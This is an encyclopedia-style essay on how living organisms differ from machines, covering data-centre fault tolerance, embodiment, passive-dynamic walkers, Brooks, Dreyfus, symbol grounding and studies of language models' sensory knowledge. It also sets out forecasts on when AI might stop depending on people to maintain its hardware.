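# Embodiment, self-repair and material limits: how machines differ from living organisms and what that implies for AI

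## The comparison between machines and living things, and the claims drawn from it

Living organisms build, feed and repair their own bodies, whereas artificial intelligence (AI) runs on computers that people design, manufacture, power and replace. Philosophers, biologists, engineers and forecasters have drawn several conclusions from this difference. Some conclude that a machine cannot be generally intelligent, or that it cannot have goals of its own. Others expect that AI will continue to need people to maintain its hardware, or that shortages of chips and electricity will limit its growth. These conclusions are separate, but writers often use evidence for one to argue for another.

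### A month without human help

Consider a wild baboon and a data centre, each on its own for a month.

The baboon has to find food and water. For a sense of the amounts, *Live Fast, Die Young*, a study of an Australian monitor lizard, estimates that a 1.08 kg female needs 37 g of prey a day, or roughly her own weight in a month. A warm-blooded animal of that size needs more because it also burns food to keep warm.

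Baboons bite one another, and their canine teeth leave long cuts. Matsumoto-Oda, Utsumi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-species differences in wound-healing rate*, found that such wounds in wild baboons narrow by about 0.6 mm a day, which would close a cut 15 mm wide in about 25 days. The researchers also made round wounds in six captive baboons and treated them with antibiotic ointment and a day of gauze. These wounds did not heal at a significantly different speed from those of the wild baboons. Six animals are too few to rule out a small benefit from the care, but the wild baboons healed without it.

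Living things do not repair all damage to their bodies. *Din Oversees Mesenchymal Stem Cell Homeostasis in Mouse Incisors* reports that a mouse completely renews its incisors every 35 to 45 days. By adulthood, however, human teeth have lost the cells that formed them, as *Dental cell type atlas reveals stem and differentiated cell types* explains. Some animals also survive only because others help them. *Hypercarnivorous teeth and healed injuries to Canis chihliensis* describes a fossil wolf that survived with a compound fracture for longer than its bodily reserves could have lasted, which suggests that its group fed it.

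A data centre takes in electricity and must shed heat. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the audit body of the Virginia legislature, puts the demand of a larger site at 100 megawatts or more, about ten times what a town of 10,000 people uses. Some sites also need water for cooling. A typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, including technicians, electricians and network engineers.

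If those 50 people stay at home, the outcome depends on whether everybody else does too. If nobody runs the power grid, the diesel generators take over. The textbook chapter *Diesel Generators* says that large commercial data centres often plan for at least 72 hours of backup power, so without a fuel delivery the computers would probably lose power within days. If the grid keeps running, the building has a good chance of having power for the whole month, since most operators reported to JLARC no more than two minor outages per site in two years.

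AI hardware fails in use. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a job at Meta that used about 32,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of AI's arithmetic. For every 1,000 servers, the job had 2.3 interruptions a day, or about 70 a month, and hardware caused 78% of them. An interruption does not always mean that a machine is broken. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovery from such faults, cites one set of jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures, and a smaller study in which restarting the training processes could fix 73%. These figures are too far apart to rely on either. Where a restart does not help, software can often remove the faulty server and continue with a spare, until the spares run out. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, and that many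 of those failures required repair by the vendor.

A failure rate of a few per cent a month is survivable. In 2018 Microsoft sealed 864 servers in a steel tube full of dry nitrogen and left it on the seabed off Orkney for two years. The servers failed at one-eighth of the company's rate on land. Its engineers suspect that the nitrogen and the absence of people to knock into things both helped. Power came from the Orkney grid, and the few servers that broke went offline. Microsoft has since ended the project, according to Xataka On's *Microsoft’s Undersea Data Center Has Been a Success*. Large training jobs tolerate failures less well, because in the usual arrangement one failed GPU halts all the others.

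Both the baboon and the data centre can get through the month if the baboon has prey and the data centre has a working grid. By the end, the baboon's wound has closed, but the data centre has fewer working servers than it started with. The data centre has what engineers call fault tolerance. It keeps working while some parts are broken, but nothing repairs them.

### Metabolism, models and hardware

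Metabolism is the chemistry by which an organism breaks down what it eats and uses the products as fuel and building material. Biologists often measure its energy use as a rate. The basal metabolic rate is the rate at which an animal uses energy at rest, and the field metabolic rate, as *Resource requirements for ecosystem conservation* explains, also includes the energy used to move about and find food. The field rate of the female monitor lizard averages 183 kilojoules a day, or about 2 watts, which covers upkeep, growth and eggs. Electricity provides a computer with energy but not with the material to build its chips.

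A language model is a program that predicts text. Its parameters, also called weights, are a very long list of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers. The model takes in a batch of text and predicts each next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software compares the predictions with the real text, calculates which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, makes those changes, and moves on to the next batch. In the Meta cluster, one such step normally takes about 20 seconds, and a full training run covers trillions of tokens. Running the trained model, called inference, means feeding it a user's text and calculating a reply token by token. The parameters normally do not change during inference.

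Compute is the amount of calculation that all this takes, usually counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). For a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training text, a common rule of thumb is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

so that 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens come to about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. No ordinary processor could get through that in a useful time. An accelerator is a chip that does very many such operations in parallel, and the GPU is the most common kind. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sketches where accelerators come from in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Miners dig high-purity quartz, manufacturers turn it into silicon wafers, and lithography machines etch the wafers into chips. The chips then need a large building and a source of power. The etching happens in chip factories, or fabs, and for the most advanced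 AI chips that mostly means those of one Taiwanese company, TSMC.

An AI model's parameters are information that hardware stores and uses. A team can save the parameters to a file, called a checkpoint, and load it on other machines, which can't be done with a baboon. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a model trained on 480 GPUs in 60 servers, with four more servers in reserve. Hardware problems occurred almost every week. Each time a server failed, the team replaced it with a spare and restarted from the latest checkpoint, losing only the work done since. A faulty machine can also damage the parameters themselves. Salpekar and colleagues describe a case in which 32 parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million, and they traced the fault to a single server. Faults of this kind took several hours to several days to track down. The claim that an AI system would "survive" something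 is therefore ambiguous, since it could refer to the file or the machines.

### The four claims

The capability claim is that a system without a self-maintaining body cannot do certain things. The agency claim is that such a system has no goals or understanding of its own, whatever it can do. The dependence claim is that AI cannot persist or grow without people to maintain its hardware. The resource claim is that supplies of chips, memory, electricity or materials cap how far or how fast AI can grow.

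Each of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, a system that proves theorems no mathematician can prove could run on servers whose power supplies burn out every few years and have to be replaced by a technician. The dependence claim would be true of this system, but the capability claim would be false as far as it concerns mathematics. The system's need for repairs is not evidence about its ability to prove theorems.

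*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, discusses a larger version of the same case. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, thinks an AI model could one day make all the high-level decisions for a society while people with cameras and earpieces followed its instructions and did the manual work. He thinks this could happen a decade or more before robots could do that work cheaply enough to take over. Such a model would be better than people at planning and administration, but it would still stop running if they stopped working. Cotra adds that AI could have every skill it needed to run its own power plants and still depend on people because nobody had put it in charge of any.

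The agency claim, in turn, could be true even if the dependence claim were false. If robots ran every mine, fab and power station, someone could still hold that the whole system had no goals of its own. Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, comes close to this position. He holds that only a self-producing, or autopoietic, system has its own goals, and that a tool's intelligence is really its programmer's. He grants that a machine might repair itself, but points out that its parts might not repair themselves, whereas an organism's cells do. The resource claim could also survive without the dependence claim, since a shortage of memory chips would slow an industry run by robots just as surely as one run by people.

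Some writers connect the claim about agency to the claim about capability, using a further premise. Bruiger suspects that general intelligence may be possible only for agents. If he is right, whatever supports the agency claim also supports the capability claim. But this suspicion needs separate evidence, and someone can reject it and still accept everything else he says about goals.

### Three kinds of limit

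People who say that machines "cannot" do something may mean that it is impossible in principle, that nobody yet knows how to build a machine that does it, or that doing it costs too much or uses something scarce.

A limit in principle is one that no engineering can overcome, because a law of physics or the meaning of a word rules out the alternative. Bruiger's view of goals implies such a limit. If having goals requires producing oneself, then no system that people build and maintain has goals, whatever it scores on tests, and the dispute is about whether to accept that definition.

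The limits of present engineering can change quickly. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs suffers a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole job took up to 10 of those minutes, which left 8 for training, or 44% of the time. They raised that share to 80% by restarting only the group of machines with the fault while the others kept training, although the GPUs failed just as often. Lee gives a harder example, a finger that heals after a cut. He doubts that anyone can make one from steel and plastic, but he doesn't call it impossible because he expects that enough capable AI would find some way, perhaps after decades.

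In some cases the engineering already works, and the limit is cost or supply. Six years ago Lee visited Starship and watched its small delivery robots carry lunches around a campus. He expected to see them everywhere soon, but that hasn't happened. He is not sure why, and guesses that the reasons are maintenance labour and thin profits. Electricity in Virginia is a clearer case. JLARC forecasts that demand would double within ten years if nothing constrained it, mainly because of data centres. Meeting even half of that unconstrained demand would take about one large new gas plant every two years for 15 years, assuming the state's clean-energy law is set aside. Utilities know how to build gas plants, but building so many in that time would be difficult.

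A working prototype refutes the claim that something is impossible, but it provides little evidence about its price. A shortage of electrical transformers is irrelevant to what a machine could in principle understand.

### From cybernetics to the present dispute

The comparison is older than AI as a field. In 1948 the mathematician Norbert Wiener subtitled his book *Cybernetics* "Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine", and he treated nervous systems and automatic gun-aiming devices as examples of feedback. In the same year the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a set of four linked electrical units. After a disturbance it switched through its own settings until its readings came back within bounds, much as a body regains its normal temperature, but it could not repair a broken wire. AI research in the 1950s mostly left the body out. Allen Newell and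 Herbert Simon later stated its working assumption, that manipulating symbols is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. In 1966 the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that things matter to an organism because its existence is precarious, and in the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela made self-production the defining mark of life. Bruiger's argument draws on all three.

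Forecasters now use the same comparison. In January 2026 Cotra proposed a milestone she calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and supporting industry that could keep making copies of themselves if every human died. She wrote that they would have to "continuously battle entropy like our own bodies do". She thinks this milestone will more likely than not be reached within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median forecast is fifty years. They disagree partly about what today's humanoid robots lack. Cotra suspects that the main problem is their control software, and that better AI will fix it. Lee thinks the bodies themselves fall short, especially in their hands and in how long they run before a part wears out.

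## What it means for intelligence to be embodied

Cotra and Lee's disagreement over humanoid robots is partly about how much a skill depends on the body that performs it. Researchers who think skills depend heavily on the body call intelligence embodied, but they mean different things by "body". The roboticists Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier wrote in 1999 that intelligence "requires a physical instantiation, a body". A chess program on a laptop has a physical instantiation, but it doesn't have a body in the way that a cricket does.

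### Senses of the word

Ziemke (2003), in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, distinguishes six notions of embodiment, the broadest of which is structural coupling. Under a definition he takes from Quick and colleagues, a system is embodied in an environment if, whenever both exist, some states of each can disturb the other. Their example is a granite outcrop in the Antarctic, which counts as embodied because the wind acts on the rock and the rock diverts the wind.

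Few cognitive scientists want a definition of embodiment that covers rocks. Three of Ziemke's other notions are stricter, requiring respectively a physical body, a body that resembles an organism's, and a living body. The remaining two are historical and social. Historical embodiment means that a system's present form results from its past interactions with its surroundings. Social embodiment concerns the role of posture, gesture and facial expression in interactions between people.

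Arguments about AI mostly use five senses of "embodied", which partly overlap with Ziemke's list. The weakest is physical realisation, which excludes only abstract things such as an algorithm that no machine is running. The second is more demanding and requires sensors and motors. Ziemke mentions it but leaves it off his list because he finds it hard to say how a sensor differs from anything else through which the world affects a system. The third, coupling through action, requires a loop in which the system's actions change what it senses next, and what it senses changes its actions. In the fourth, the shape and materials of the body do part of a job that a controller would otherwise have to do. Finally, some writers reserve the word for living bodies, which produce and maintain themselves. The biologist Johannes Jaeger, who describes embodiment as a union of symbol and matter, also has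 organisms in mind.

| | Physically realised | Sensors and motors | Coupled through action | Shape does part of the work | Living body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Yes, while it runs | No | Only to the game | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes | In older models | No |
| Robot arm | Yes | Yes | If it senses what it handles | Usually little | No |
| Remotely operated robot | Yes | Yes | Through its operator | Depends on the design | No |
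| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An old thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts, so the strip bends as the room warms and breaks the heating circuit. The strip both measures the temperature and operates the switch, without any calculation. A digital thermostat does the same job with a sensor and a program. A factory arm that repeats a recorded movement senses the angles of its own joints but not the part it is meant to weld, so it carries on welding even if someone removes the part. If a camera guides its movements, the arm becomes coupled to the part.

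Whether a remotely operated robot is embodied depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. The robot's camera shows the operator what its last movement did, and the operator chooses the next one, so the loop exists only if the system includes the operator. A chess program is also coupled to an environment, since each of its moves changes the position it will face next, but that environment is limited to a board of 64 squares.

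The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is embodied in all of these senses. It builds long corkscrew-shaped filaments and swims by rotating them; their shape converts the rotation into thrust. It compares the current concentration of a nutrient with the concentration a few seconds ago, and changes direction less often when the concentration is rising. Yet it can't play chess. Neither can a thermostat, although it is embodied in more of these senses than a chess program is. So having a body is not enough for the kind of intelligence needed to play chess. Whether a body is necessary depends on which sense of embodiment we mean.

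Embodiment may also depend on a system's history. Ziemke quotes Riegler's *When is a cognitive system embodied?* (2002), which holds that a system is embodied if it has gained competence in the environment in which it developed. On this view, a computer program can qualify if it organised itself and was not explicitly designed. A chess program that learned by playing against itself would then have a better claim to embodiment than one whose programmers specified how to evaluate positions, even if both ran on the same laptop.

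### How a body can replace calculation

Ziemke describes a small wheeled robot that Lund, Webb and Hallam built to imitate the way crickets find one another by sound. It looked nothing like a cricket, but its two microphones were as far apart as a cricket's ears. This spacing reduced the internal processing it needed to pick out certain sound frequencies. Researchers call this morphological computation, meaning that the form of a body reduces the need for calculation.

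The standard example is a machine that walks without a motor. McGeer (1990), in *Passive Dynamic Walking*, explains it by starting from a wagon wheel without a rim. The wheel tips forward over the spoke it stands on until the next spoke hits the ground, and each impact takes away some of its speed. If neighbouring spokes are an angle 2*α* apart, the speed after an impact is *η* times the speed before it, where

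*η* = 1 − (1 − cos 2*α*) / (1 + *r*²)

and *r* measures how far the wheel's mass is spread out from the hub, as a fraction of the length of a spoke. McGeer compares his walker with a wheel for which *α* is 0.3 radians, a typical value for human walking, and *r* is 0.5. These values make *η* about 0.86, so each impact costs the wheel 14% of its speed and 26% of its kinetic energy. On flat ground it soon stops.

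On a slope, the wheel gains a fixed amount of energy *E* by descending during each step. If its kinetic energy just before one impact is *K*, then just before the next it is

*K*′ = *η*²*K* + *E*.

A wheel that rolls too fast loses more energy at the impact than the slope gives back, so it slows down. One that rolls too slowly speeds up, as long as it has enough speed to get over the next spoke. Without a sensor to measure the speed or a program to correct it, the energy settles at *E*/(1 − *η*²), and a small deviation shrinks to about 74% of its size with every step.

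A walker needs only two legs if each swings forward in time to catch the machine. A step starts with the legs apart, as the rear foot leaves the ground. The body moves forward over the standing leg, as the wheel did over its spoke, while the free leg swings forward from the hip like a pendulum. In an idealised version with semicircular feet, the free leg is in position after about two-thirds of a full pendulum period, whatever the length of the step. The front foot then lands and the legs swap roles. The machine loses some energy in the impact and regains it by moving down the slope. McGeer started his machine by hand at the top of a ramp, and after a few steps it settled into a steady gait. On a 2.5% slope it walked at 0.46 metres per second. He calculated that each step reduced a deviation in its speed to 70% of its previous size, close to the figure for the wheel.

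McGeer used extra legs to keep his machines from falling sideways. *A Three-Dimensional Passive-Dynamic Walking Robot with Two Legs and Knees* (Collins, Wisse and Ruina, 2001) describes a machine without them. The first version twisted about its vertical axis as its legs swung. Friction at the feet wasn't enough to stop the twisting, so the researchers fixed a weighted arm to each leg so that each arm swung with the leg on the opposite side, and the robot kept its heading. A conventional robot would have needed to sense the twist and calculate a correction. The finished machine weighed 4.8 kg and walked down a 3.1-degree slope using 1.3 watts, all supplied by gravity.

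To walk on level ground, such a machine needs a motor to supply the energy that the slope provided. The usual measure of efficiency is the cost of transport, which is the energy used divided by the weight times the distance. Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2005), in *Supporting Online Material for Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers*, recorded the battery voltage and current of a 12.7 kg robot built at Cornell. It used 11 watts on average, including its electronics, for a cost of transport of 0.2, about the same as a person's. Its control program had 68 lines, and its processor received about 20 bits of sensor data per step. Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2004), in *Powered bipedal robots based on unpowered walking toys*, calculated a cost of 3.2, or 16 times as much, for Asimo, a Honda humanoid whose computer controls every joint angle with motors. The ratio is rough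 because they based Asimo's figure on its battery capacity, weight and reported speed. Machine Design's *They walk like men* reports the Cornell researchers' estimate that Asimo uses at least ten times as much energy as a human.

Asimo used more energy, but it could climb stairs, turn and stand on one foot, whereas the Cornell robot could only walk forward. Even at its best, the Cornell robot walked successfully on about 30% of attempts, and about one of its parts broke per day of testing. A passive design also does not guarantee efficiency. An MIT robot that Collins and colleagues built on the same principle had a cost of transport of 10.5, because it carried a powerful computer on a light body and walked slowly. In *Control based on passive dynamic walking*, Bhounsule (2017) concludes that robots of this kind save energy but have shown limited stability, robustness and versatility.

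The word "computation" is a little misleading here, because a swinging leg doesn't solve an equation any more than a falling stone does. People found the right lengths and weights and built them into the machines. McGeer did this by calculation, and Collins, Wisse and Ruina mostly by tinkering. Their walkers show that a well-shaped body can make walking much easier to control, but not that walking requires such a body. Asimo walked without one, though it used more energy and needed more programming.

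### Brooks and robots without maps

In his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation", the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks attacked the usual design of the time for intelligent machines, in which a robot turned its sensor readings into a symbolic description of the room, searched that description for a plan, and then carried out the plan.

Brooks objected that researchers were doing the difficult part themselves when they decided, for example, that a room contains chairs and that the relevant fact about a chair is that a person can sit on it. Once the programmer had reduced the world to a few such facts, the program had little left to do. He also appealed to evolution, which took billions of years to get from single cells to animals that move and see well, but comparatively little time to get from there to language and expert knowledge. He inferred that reasoning is fairly simple to develop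 in something that can already sense and move.

Brooks's alternative was to build a robot in layers, each of which connects sensing to action by itself. The bottom layer of his robot Allen used sonar to keep it away from obstacles. With only that layer, Allen sat in a room until someone approached, and then moved away. The next layer sent Allen in a new random direction about every ten seconds, while the bottom layer still prevented collisions. A third detected distant places and steered Allen towards them, overriding the random wandering. Brooks tested each layer in a real room before he added another. Allen had no central map. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, since a robot that measures the distance to a chair again doesn't need a stored record of where the chair was.

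This works best for things within range of the sensors. A robot that has to fetch a key from a room it left an hour ago needs some record of the key. Brooks's position was less absolute than his title suggests. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes his later complaint that critics took him to want no representation at all. His evolutionary argument is weaker, because we can't infer how hard an ability is to engineer from how long it took to evolve. Engineers can work on reasoning without first reproducing the abilities of insects.

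Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, disputed the need for robots. In *Intelligence without Robots*, he argued that a program can act in a real environment made of software, such as an operating system or a database, where experiments cost less. Such a program would be coupled to its environment through its actions, without having a body that moves through space.

Brooks was attacking symbolic AI, in which people write the system's internal description of the world. His complaint about programmers mostly doesn't apply to a neural network that learns from camera images which features to use. It applies better to a model trained on text, because the people who wrote the text had already divided the world into categories such as chairs and rooms. Brooks also held, in a 1990 paper that Ziemke quotes, that an intelligent system needs sensors and actuators to ground its representations in the physical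 world. This claim does apply to language models, and because it is a claim about what a system can do, their abilities count as evidence for or against it.

### Dreyfus on skill and rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised symbolic AI from the 1960s onward. He took from Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty the idea that people mostly cope with familiar situations without consulting a theory of them. For example, while a learner driver changes gear at the speeds the instructor names, an experienced driver hears the engine, feels the hill and changes gear in the middle of a conversation. Dreyfus denied that the experienced driver is following the learner's rules faster or following more rules.

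His main argument for this concerns relevance. Suppose all of a person's knowledge consists of facts and rules. To act sensibly, the person has to pick out the facts that matter now. The University of Houston's *Dreyfus Class Presentation* (1998), a class handout, gives the example of betting on a horse race. The jockey's record matters, and the goldenrod growing by the track normally doesn't, but it does if the jockey is allergic to it. A rule about allergies would have exceptions too, so the person would need another rule to say when it applies, and so on without end. People evidently don't do this, so their grasp of what matters can't consist of rules alone.

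Fixing in advance what can matter stops the regress, which is why chess suits a computer. Physics World's *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* explains Dreyfus's view that this turns a situation into an artificial world, and that no "frame of all frames" covers every situation at once. A program can therefore win at chess without refuting Dreyfus.

In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), Dreyfus argued that Brooks had not solved the problem by getting rid of the map, because his robots responded to fixed features of their surroundings and could not recognise when a feature's significance had changed. Allen, one of these robots, would back away from anyone who approached, including someone who had come to change its battery.

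The regress argument applies to systems whose knowledge people write down as rules. According to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, an encyclopedia article, researchers at first ridiculed his ideas, but by the 1980s people working on robots and neural networks had rediscovered some of them. A network trained on examples has no written list of what is relevant. With enough races in its training data, it could learn to take the goldenrod into account only when the jockey is allergic. The hardware still follows exact rules, but they are about arithmetic rather than horses. Dreyfus's argument does not settle whether such a network can become skilled.

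Dreyfus had a separate argument about neural networks, which Ziemke quotes from a 1996 paper. He argued that any set of examples fits many generalisations, and that people tend to choose the same ones because they have similar bodies, with a front and a back and an inside and an outside. A network without a body lacks these distinctions, and Dreyfus thought the odds against its generalising as people do were "overwhelming". He concluded that networks would have to go into humanoid robots.

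This argument does apply to systems that learn from data, but it is a prediction, and an incomplete one. Human writing is full of distinctions that come from having a body, as when people write of grasping an idea or falling behind with their work. A network trained on enough of this writing might learn human habits of generalising from the text. Even if it generalised differently, it could still do the task well, though its mistakes would be unlike ours.

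Some later writers claim more than this reasoning supports. Colarossi, in *Focusing On The Brain, Ignoring the Body*, uses Merleau-Ponty to argue that AI is "doomed to failure". One of his reasons is that a simulation can't interact with the world as a body does. His example is the video game *The Sims*, whose characters learn nothing from what happens to them, but this example does not apply to programs that do learn. His other reason is that a program could not experience the colour red. This may be true, but a system without conscious experience might still solve problems.

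### Who forms and maintains the body

In machine learning, "embodied AI" usually means a real or simulated robot. *Glamour muscles* (Beaulieu and Kriegman, 2023) argues that this use of the word misses what is special about living bodies. They see no difference in principle between choosing a movement and choosing a word. A robot can choose where to look and so gather its own data, but a program with a large enough set of recordings could learn the same things, perhaps less efficiently. Engineers have also already decided what the robot can sense and do, so it will not turn its light sensors into smoke detectors, however useful that would be.

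Beaulieu and Kriegman argue that an organism takes part in making and remaking its body, including the parts that determine what it can sense. People do this work for robots, designing, building and maintaining the body so that the learning algorithm has something to control. Beaulieu and Kriegman call such robots "glamour muscles" because they copy the look and movement of living things without helping to make or remake their own bodies. They conclude that a program that couldn't move at all might, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a walking, talking robot.

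In the late 1950s, the cyberneticist Gordon Pask described a device that developed a sensitivity to vibration he had not designed into any component. He grew metal threads in a solution by passing current through it, and he supplied energy for further growth only where the threads' output showed a response to sound. However, Pask himself had decided that the device should respond to sound.

The charge is largely fair as a description of present machines. Engineers did this kind of work when they replaced failed servers during the training of LLM360 K2, as did the researchers who kept mending the Cornell walker. It is less clear that the difference limits what machines can do. Beaulieu and Kriegman say that a system able to remake its own senses could tackle problems for which nobody knows in advance what to measure. But new senses usually arise over many generations, and no individual animal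 grows an eye because it would be useful. People who needed to detect X-rays built instruments. A machine that could design a sensor and have someone attach it would get the same benefit, while still depending on people to maintain it.

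## Thinking without a body: what language models and robots show

Language models learn mostly from text, and they write essays, programs and proofs without having touched or moved anything. If Brooks was right that an intelligent system needs sensors and actuators, a language model should lack something important, and we should be able to identify it.

### The argument from grounding

Grounding is the link between a symbol or concept and the things in the world it is about. The case against language models has three premises and a conclusion:

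1. To understand a word, a system needs some contact with what the word is about.
2. This contact requires senses and the ability to act.
3. A system trained only on text has neither.
4. So a system trained only on text does not understand the words it uses.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Harnad (1990) gave a reason someone might accept the first premise. He imagined a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each word leads to more words, never to a horse or a river. Harnad thought a computer manipulating symbols was in the same position. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still teaches that text is ungrounded, just as other symbols are.

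*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains that Harnad was criticising symbolic AI. He thought the problem had a solution, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes his proposal. A system first keeps analogue traces of what reaches its sensors, then reduces them to the features that separate one category from another. Names for the categories form a basic vocabulary, and combinations of those names supply the rest of the language. In Harnad's best-known example, someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" from experience can learn "zebra" from a description.

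On this account, most words can get their meaning from other words, as long as some get it another way. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), which includes a conversation with GPT-4, Harnad calls the first route indirect grounding and the second direct grounding. He also distinguishes Turing's original test, in which a machine must converse like a person, from a robotic version in which it must also act like one. The question about language models is whether indirect grounding can work without any direct grounding.

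The linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, answered that it can't. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are the things speakers want to convey or get done. If *E* is the set of expressions and *I* the set of intents, then

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*,

and each pair (*e*, *i*) in *M* matches an expression with an intent that it can serve. To understand *e* is to work out *i*. When someone says "Open the window!", *i* concerns an actual window. A model trained on text receives an enormous number of expressions but no intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it has nothing from which to learn the relation.

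They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the undersea cable. O knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. O handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's suggestions. O doesn't know which objects "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them, but O has no useful reply.

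Bender and Koller conclude from the story that O does not understand English, which is a version of the agency claim. They also conclude that O would eventually give itself away, a version of the capability claim that experiments can test. When they put A's question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give far more sensible answers to such questions. They also have much more to learn from than O, who has heard only two islanders chatting. A large model's training text includes building instructions, survival guides and many accounts of bears.

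Better answers count against the second conclusion but not the first. If a chatbot's advice saved A's life, Bender and Koller could still say that A supplied all the meaning when she read it.

### Chalmers on thinking without senses

The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the second premise. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), he asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never had senses or even mental images. He starts with the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna's "floating man" thought experiment, in which a man comes into existence fully formed in empty air, sees and feels nothing, and still knows that he exists. This man has senses but isn't using them, so Chalmers then imagines an AI system that has no senses and thinks only about arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two and proving that there are infinitely many primes.

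Chalmers argues that if we can coherently imagine a being that thinks without senses, such a being is possible unless there is a specific reason why not. He considers some possible reasons. One is that all concepts consist partly of sensory experience, which is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". Another is that all thinking involves the body, action, or tools in the environment. He finds good arguments that some thinking does, but not that all thinking must. He admits that this is far from conclusive, since someone might yet discover that real thinking has a hidden ingredient that depends on the senses. In that case, he says, we could call what the machine does "schminking", and a machine that schminks would be on a par with a person who thinks.

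Unlike a pure thinker, a language model receives and produces text, and Chalmers argues that language itself can provide contact with the world. Most people who think about Barack Obama have never met him. They can think about him because they learned his name from others, in a chain that leads back to him. A system that received only text could join the same chain. If this is right, the first premise can still be true, but the contact it requires does not have to come through the system's own senses.

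Chalmers argues that language models' lack of senses does not show that they can't think, though he does not claim that they do. He accepts that a system without senses could not fully grasp "red", "painful", "loud", "walking" or "dancing", and perhaps not our ordinary notion of space. It could still use these words competently, as a colour scientist who had spent her life in a black-and-white room could talk about red.

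People who are blind from birth can know about colour without ever having seen it. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, summarise studies in which people born with limited vision represented and responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do. They evidently learn a great deal about colour from language. But blind people can hear, touch and move, and Xu and colleagues point out that what people learn by touch is related to what they learn by sight. No known person has grown up without any senses, and Chalmers thinks that, given ordinary biology, such a person would probably never develop thought. The studies therefore show that people can do without one sense, but not that they can do without all of them.

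### What text conveys about the senses

A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, so researchers can measure how far apart two words are inside the model. If "orange" lies between "red" and "yellow", the model has picked up part of the structure of colour. Chalmers cites work by the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and others suggesting that models trained only on text arrange colours and spatial directions in nearly the same way as models also trained on images. This makes sense, because people constantly write about colours and places in ways that reflect how they are related. A matching arrangement explains how a model can answer questions about colours it has never seen, but it doesn't show that the model experiences colour.

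Xu and colleagues tested many more kinds of knowledge, using about 4,400 English words that people had already rated on 18 scales. Six scales measured how much people experience a concept through a given sense, and five measured how much they experience it through actions with a given part of the body. The other seven measured properties not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how exciting a word is or how large the thing it names is. The researchers gave the same instructions to four models from 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI and PaLM and Gemini from Google. The models kept replying that they had no body and could not experience anything, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each concept. The task therefore tested what the models could tell about people.

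For each model and each scale, Xu and colleagues checked whether the model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another. This was true in 16 of 28 comparisons on the seven general scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the movement scales. All six sensory and movement matches came from GPT-4. The researchers suggest that people may describe movements less often than other things, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body, but the ratings do not show which explanation is right.

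GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images and text, GPT-3.5 and PaLM only on text. The models with image training came closer to people mainly on scales connected with vision. For example, GPT-4's ratings of how concrete a word is had a correlation of 0.93 with people's, up from 0.71 for GPT-3.5, but both models scored 0.64 on emotional arousal. (A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is none.) Across all 18 scales, the strength of a scale's connection with vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. GPT-4 may differ from GPT-3.5 in many ways that OpenAI has not published, so this comparison can't prove that the images caused the improvement, although one would expect this pattern if they did. The improvement also extended to scales connected with touch, a sense none of the models had.

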